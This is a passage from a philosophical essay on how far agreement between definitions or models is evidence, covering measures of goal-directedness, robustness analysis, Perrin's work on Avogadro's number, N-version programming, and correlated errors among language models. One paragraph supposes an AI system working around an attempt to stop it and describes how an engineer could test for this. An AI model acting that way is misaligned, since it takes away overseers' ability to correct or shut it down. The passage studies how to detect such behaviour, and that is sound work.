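Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion, mainly by finding difficulties for MEG. Some of these are minor. In one example, a mouse wanders through a maze with no cheese, so every path is equally good for getting cheese, and they conclude that the definition is too permissive. But MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and that seems right. They also show that calculations can become intractable when several agents respond to one another, but accept that being unable to measure something doesn't prove it isn't there.

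Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger point about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese in a maze may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behavior fits all three. We could replace the cheese with bread to test this, but further experiments would still leave other distinctions open. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

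A property can depend on a frame and still be a matter of fact. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but a simple rule converts one measurement into the other. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of machine, but the invariance theorem limits the difference between the values for any two universal machines to a constant. Abel and colleagues have no comparable rule for agency. They say they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim, so they can't say how much two frames can differ. Their argument also doesn't show that every frame is equally good. For example, describing a rock as wanting to convince people that it is a rock adds nothing to what we can already predict from its weight and shape.

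Some partial results of the right kind exist. Multiplying every value in a goal by the same nonzero number, or adding a constant to every value, doesn't change MEG. MacDermott and colleagues also prove an inequality about goals further in the future. If a system's actions can affect next week only through tomorrow, its score for goals about tomorrow is at least as high as its score for goals about next week. Kenton and colleagues find that leaving a variable out of a model has somewhat predictable effects. If the mouse's real goal is missing, for instance, their method labels the direct causes of that goal as goals instead.

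None of these results limits how much the score can change when entirely different variables are chosen. A system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible MEG score for goals about its own actions and 0 for goals about anything it can't influence. The choice of variables can therefore move the score across its whole range, much as the choice of machine can for Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

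The invariance theorem does apply to the method of Orseau and colleagues, but it creates a problem by limiting how strongly behavior can favor an agent over a device. Suppose we weight agents and devices by the length of the shortest program that describes them. Some program of c bits can take any goal and work out the best actions for it. Combining this program with the description of an agent's goal gives a device that behaves identically to the agent, so the device explanation is never more than c bits longer. The odds in favor of an agent can therefore never exceed 2ᶜ to 1, however long we watch. If c is 10, the limit is about 1,000 to 1. On a machine with planning built in, c could be close to 0, and then no behavior could make an agent much more likely than a device.

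Orseau and colleagues consider also penalizing devices for the time their programs take to run. But their method doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so this could make everything look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for complicated goals. This may give sensible answers, but they chose the factor of two to restore the balance, and the concept of agency doesn't require it.

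### Is the field waiting for its Turing?

A more optimistic explanation is that the concept is definite but nobody has analyzed it well enough yet. Someone might still analyze goal-directedness as successfully as Turing analyzed calculability.

The comparison with computability is less encouraging than it looks. Before Turing's analysis, logicians already had two equivalent definitions and agreed about clear cases such as the Ackermann function. Researchers on agency have no such equivalence, and they disagree about the thermostat. Dennett treats it as a borderline case, Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent, and MEG gives it the highest possible score.

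Kenton's test is probably the closest thing the field has to Turing's analysis, since it starts from a direct account of how a firm that sets its prices differs from a rock that happens to block a pipe. It has had some influence, but *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), for example, bases its definition of agency on the test and so didn't arrive at it independently. The test also depends on a distinction between mechanisms and other variables that Kenton and colleagues leave to the modeler, and Turing's analysis has no comparable gap. Finally, the test implies that a network that beats every human at chess isn't an agent once its training stops, which many people will hesitate to accept.

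The definitions may also describe several concepts, as definitions of complexity seem to. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, advise against looking for a single canonical definition. They propose describing each system by how far it has each of seven capacities, including goal-directedness, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva that swims toward light and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room both have some of these capacities, so Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that they are agents of a limited kind.

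The three systems support this view. Ending up in an unlikely state, recovering from disturbances, adapting to new consequences and having a purpose of one's own are different properties. The ball recovers from a push but can't adapt to a change in what its motion leads to. The trained chess network reaches outcomes that random play almost never would, but can't adapt to new rules by itself. Of the three, only the bacterium maintains itself. If "goal-directed" covers all of these properties, the definitions disagree partly because they measure different things, and no single analysis could make them equivalent.

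This would not remove the free parameters, since each property still needs a boundary, a baseline or a set of variables. But the reason for asking can settle some of these choices. For example, an engineer may want to know whether an AI system will work around an attempt to stop it. The engineer can include the off switch, and whatever the system can do to it, in the model. The engineer can then change what happens when someone presses the switch, tell the system about the change, and see whether its behavior changes. How a bacterium maintains itself has little bearing on the result, and the engineer doesn't need to decide whether a thermostat is an agent.

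## How much agreement proves, and when it is independent

Unlike researchers on agency, the logicians of the 1930s had definitions that agreed. How strongly this agreement suggests that they captured the concept depends on how likely they would have been to agree if they had all missed it. Scientists face a similar question when several experiments or models give the same result, and philosophers have been arguing about it since the nineteenth century.

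### From consilience to robustness

William Whewell, an English philosopher and historian of science, thought that a theory gets especially strong support when it explains kinds of facts its author didn't have in mind. He called this *consilience*, or "jumping together". His main example was Newton's law of gravitation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *William Whewell*). Newton inferred from the orbits of Jupiter's moons that a force pulls them toward Jupiter and weakens with the square of the distance. He separately inferred the same rule for a force toward the Sun from the planets' orbits, and the law also covered falling bodies and the tides.

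Whewell also asked whether a theory could explain new facts without ad hoc changes. Supporters of phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, could explain changes in weight only by giving it a negative weight. Adjusting a definition to match an earlier one, as Bernstein and Vazirani did with quantum Turing machines, can seem similarly ad hoc.

Ecologists simplify so much that all their models are false in some respect. The ecologist Richard Levins therefore recommended, in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), studying the same question with several models that simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if the models agree, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

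One of his examples was the claim that species in an unpredictable environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. His first model had a few distinct environments, and his second had a continuous range. Neither included genetics, so he added a third with a gene that comes in two forms. All three supported the claim.

Levins also described a case in which agreement was misleading. A standard equation for the size x of a population is

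dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where r is the growth rate and K is the number of individuals the environment can support. If K varies, the equation implies that species with a higher r have smaller populations on average. Another biologist, Leigh, got the same result from equations for many predators and prey. But in both models a high r also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had intended r to mean. The result can even reverse if something else kills a fixed proportion p of the population. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, that is 500 for r = 0.2 and 800 for r = 0.5.

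Levins treated definitions differently from models. He wanted to measure how broad a species' niche is, and found two formulas that met all his requirements, one based on Shannon's entropy and the other on one of Rényi's alternatives. In his data on Puerto Rican fruit flies, *Drosophila melanogaster* had a broader seasonal niche than an unnamed species by the first measure (14.4 against 13.9) but a narrower one by the second (10.5 against 12.0). He wrote that neither measure was "true" in the sense that one proposed structure for hemoglobin can be. Agreement between models is evidence of a fact about nature, but when people define a vague concept, there may be no such fact to discover.

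### When the models share an assumption

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected to Levins's method. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) describes three situations they considered. A modeler may know that at least one of the models is true, know that they are all false, or not know either way. A shared result has to be true only in the first situation. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that Levins wanted all the models to share a biological assumption, so the models could not be independent.

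Weisberg accepts the argument for arbitrary sets of models, but replies that modelers also investigate *why* their models agree. His example is a pair of equations for the number of prey V and predators P:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is the rate at which they turn caught prey into new predators. The average populations are V = m/(ab) for the prey and P = r/a for the predators. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so on average there are more prey and fewer predators. For example, with r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the averages are 25 prey and 10 predators (in thousands, say). A pesticide that kills both at a rate of 0.1 changes them to 30 and 9.

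This result, called the *Volterra principle*, still holds if we limit how much each predator can eat, or if we limit how many prey the environment can support, even though the populations then no longer oscillate forever. Weisberg then identifies the structure that produces the result in every model. It follows from this structure that if the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the deaths of predators mostly control the number of prey, a general pesticide will help the prey. We have to observe a real population to know whether it meets this condition.

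The agreement between definitions of computability also supports the conditional claim that if every step of a system is recursive, the system computes only recursive functions. Turing argued from analysis, rather than observation, that a human calculator meets this condition.

### Ruling out a rival explanation

The philosopher William Wimsatt called agreement between different ways of detecting something *robustness*. He gave a simple argument for its value. If each of n methods has a probability p of being misleading, and they fail independently, the probability that all n are misleading is pⁿ. For five methods with p = 0.1, that is one in 100,000.

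Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that scientists rarely have independence of this kind and often don't need it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He first suspected that their unusual shape was responsible, but the pollen of other plants moved too. Pollen might also have moved because it was alive or came from something living, so Brown tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and these moved as well.

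These experiments were far from independent, since they shared a method and a liquid, and a flaw in either could have spoiled them all. But the mineral experiment used inorganic particles instead of pollen, and that was the one difference that mattered to someone who believed in a vital force. According to Schupbach, a new method adds support when the favored hypothesis predicts that it will give the same result and a rival that hasn't been ruled out predicts that it won't. A new method can therefore add support even if it is very similar to the old one.

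This is a better test for definitions than counting them or judging how different they look. By this test, the λ-calculus adds more evidence to that from Turing's machines than another kind of tape machine would, though neither resolves Kreisel's worry that all the definitions might share an error.

Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that this account has limits when scientists compare models instead of experiments. It is also difficult to apply to definitions, partly because an equivalence theorem could not have turned out differently, whereas Brown's minerals could have stayed still. For definitions, the probability of agreement must therefore mean how strongly someone should have expected agreement before seeing a proof. Lehtinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, makes the more modest claim that agreement between models can strengthen the indirect links between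 a result and the evidence for it without making the result highly probable.

### Perrin's measurements

Perrin described thirteen ways to determine Avogadro's number, three of which were his own, according to *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*. Chen and Hricko, in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, explain Perrin's three methods. In the first, he suspended tiny granules of gamboge, a yellow resin, in a liquid. They became sparser with height, as the air in the atmosphere does. For a small difference in height h, the ratio of the upper concentration to the lower one is

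1 − Nwh/(RT)

where N is Avogadro's number, w is the weight of a granule after subtracting its buoyancy, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. Everything except N is measurable. Suppose each granule has an effective weight of 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons, the temperature is 293 kelvin, and there are 10% fewer granules 5 micrometers higher up. Then N is about 6.1 × 10²³.

Perrin's values from this method were 6.8, 6.2 and 6.0 × 10²³. His other two methods used Einstein's equations for how far granules drift and how much they rotate. With different liquids and sizes of granule, these methods gave values between 5.5 and 7.2 × 10²³. That range is wide by modern standards, but if molecules didn't exist, there would be no obvious reason for the results to be even that close.

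The philosopher Stathis Psillos reconstructs Perrin's argument in terms of probability. The agreement makes the existence of atoms highly probable if the agreement would have been very unlikely without them, and if their existence was not very improbable to begin with. Perrin supported the second condition by ruling out other explanations of Brownian motion, such as vibrations from traffic and convection currents in the liquid. Chen and Hricko report that Peter Achinstein also emphasizes this step.

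Robert Hudson doubts that the number of methods mattered much. He says thirteen derivations instead of ten would not have decided the question in favor of atoms. In his view, Perrin trusted the value from the height experiment and used it to check the others, much as one calibrates an instrument. That experiment also let people watch granules behave as the molecules of a gas are supposed to. Penelope Maddy likewise thinks Perrin provided a new type of evidence. Perrin traced the paths of individual granules, found that they were completely irregular, and confirmed Einstein's predictions about them.

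In a third account, Chen and Hricko argue that finding a fixed number of particles in a given amount of a substance is itself a good reason to believe in separate particles, because only separate things can be counted. This supports the existence of molecules without confirming all of the kinetic theory of gases.

Jason Chen compares Perrin's more direct evidence to Turing's analysis, but he says only that the two play similar roles in justifying a conclusion, not that they have to meet the same standards. The comparison is useful, but Perrin watched granules that molecules were physically pushing, and effective calculability is a concept with no such physical effects. The closest thing to observing it is a person's judgment about whether a procedure is a case of following rules.

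### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows why more definitions soon stop helping. Let s be the probability that, if the definitions missed the concept, a shared error made them all miss it in the same way. Without a shared error, let q be the probability that each definition after the first lands on the same wrong class by coincidence. If capturing the concept guarantees agreement, then k agreeing definitions multiply the odds in favor of capture by

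1 / (s + (1 − s)q^(k−1))

The values of s and q below are invented, with q = 0.1 throughout:

| Number of definitions | No shared error (s = 0) | s = 0.01 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 99 | 10 |
| Upper limit | none | 100 | 10 |

Suppose the probability of capture starts at 50%. With s = 0.1, two agreeing definitions raise it to 84%, and five raise it to 91%. A thousand more would leave it at 91%, because the factor cannot exceed 1/s.

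Reducing s can do more. Suppose 0.06 of the 0.1 comes from one particular assumption and the rest from other sources. If someone drops that assumption and still gets the same class, s falls to about 0.04 and the upper limit rises from 10 to 25, as Schupbach's account would lead us to expect. A direct analysis of the concept can also lower s without adding a new definition.

The value of q may be much higher for definitions than for measurements. A faulty measurement of Avogadro's number could give almost any value, but mathematicians know relatively few natural classes of functions, so two mistaken definitions could easily pick out the same one. If an author knows which class to aim for and keeps adjusting a definition until it fits, q is close to 1. With q = 0.9 and s = 0.1, agreement between two definitions multiplies the odds by only 1.1.

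The formula also assumes that there is one concept with a definite extension. If there are rival groups of definitions and the definitions within each group agree, as happens with randomness, the formula can give every group the same support. Porter's uniqueness condition identifies this problem.

### Programs that fail together

Nobody can measure s for a philosophical concept, but computer scientists have measured how often separate attempts at a programming task fail together. In *N-version programming*, several people write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. Supporters of the method often assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

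Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption in the 1980s. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to qualify. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another, thoroughly tested program.

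The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of California failed 97 times, and in 94 of those cases one program from the University of Virginia also failed, although it failed in only 0.23% of all cases.

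About half of the faults involved more than one program. One came from a test of whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. They made the same mistake about geometry without being misled by the specification or, as far as anyone knows, copying each other.

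Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility was that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If something similar happens with definitions, those that survive years of criticism may each be better, but their remaining errors may be more likely to be shared.

The experiment doesn't provide a value for s or q. It counted cases in which programs failed together, even if they gave different wrong results, and it covered only one fairly small task. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately. They had claimed only that the independence assumption makes multiple versions look more reliable than they are, not that multiple versions are useless.

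Disagreement between programs can still be a useful warning. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals near Gothenburg, and turned the lights red if the results differed. This is safe even if the programs are not independent, as long as nobody treats agreement as proof that both are right. Two earlier experiments on N-version programming had treated agreement as proof, so they could not have detected a shared error.

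### Agreement between AI systems

Language models have made it easy to write many programs from one specification, and people have started experimenting with this again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But the models' errors are correlated too. In 2025, Elliot Kim and three colleagues examined more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time.

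Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. If two correct models always agree, a match favors "both right" over "both wrong" by a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.7, instead of 3. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to make similar errors. More accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues reported the same year that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities improve. Choosing two of the best models may therefore make the answers more accurate but less independent.

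Researchers also use agreement to check *autoformalization*, the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean, whose proofs a computer can check. Lean can check whether a translated statement is grammatical, but not whether it means the same as the original. In 2024 Zenan Li and colleagues had language models translate each statement several times, and used automated provers to find which translations were equivalent. They combined this with a second check, in which a model translated the formal statements back into words for comparison with the original. They reported relative improvements in accuracy of 22% to 135%, depending on the model and the method they compared it with.

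Agreement between definitions is most useful as evidence when their mistakes differ from one definition to the next. The equation (a − b) + b = a holds for all integers a and b, but someone might translate this statement into Lean using natural numbers, which have no negative values. Lean then sets 3 − 5 equal to 0, so for a = 3 and b = 5 the left side is 5 instead of 3, and the translated statement is false. If a model translates the statement ten times and makes this choice each time, the translations will be equivalent to one another and all wrong.

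Better provers don't necessarily improve the check. Any two theorems are logically equivalent, since each is provable without the other. An unlimited prover could therefore prove that a correct translation of Pythagoras's theorem is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2, much as every matroid turned out to be a "Fermat matroid". To tell whether two statements have the same meaning, researchers have to restrict the prover to fairly direct steps, and choosing the right restriction takes judgment.

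In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a broader claim about AI systems that resembles the confluence argument. They observed that different neural networks represent the same data in increasingly similar ways, even when some work with images and others with text, and proposed that the networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. Jason Chen compares this reasoning to Planck's case for his constant, which physicists had found from several very different phenomena. But the best match between image and language networks scored only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

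Later tests have produced mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues showed that a program could translate one text model's numerical representations into another's without any examples of matching pairs, which suggests that the two share much of their structure. But in 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though the same items still tended to be close neighbors in different networks.

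Even the remaining agreement may arise because people chose similar things to photograph and write about, rather than because the networks have found the structure of reality. Comparing image and text networks rules out a similarity that comes from using a single kind of data, but not one that comes from people's similar choices. A more informative test would compare networks trained on data selected in different ways, such as ordinary photographs and the recordings of an automatic sensor.
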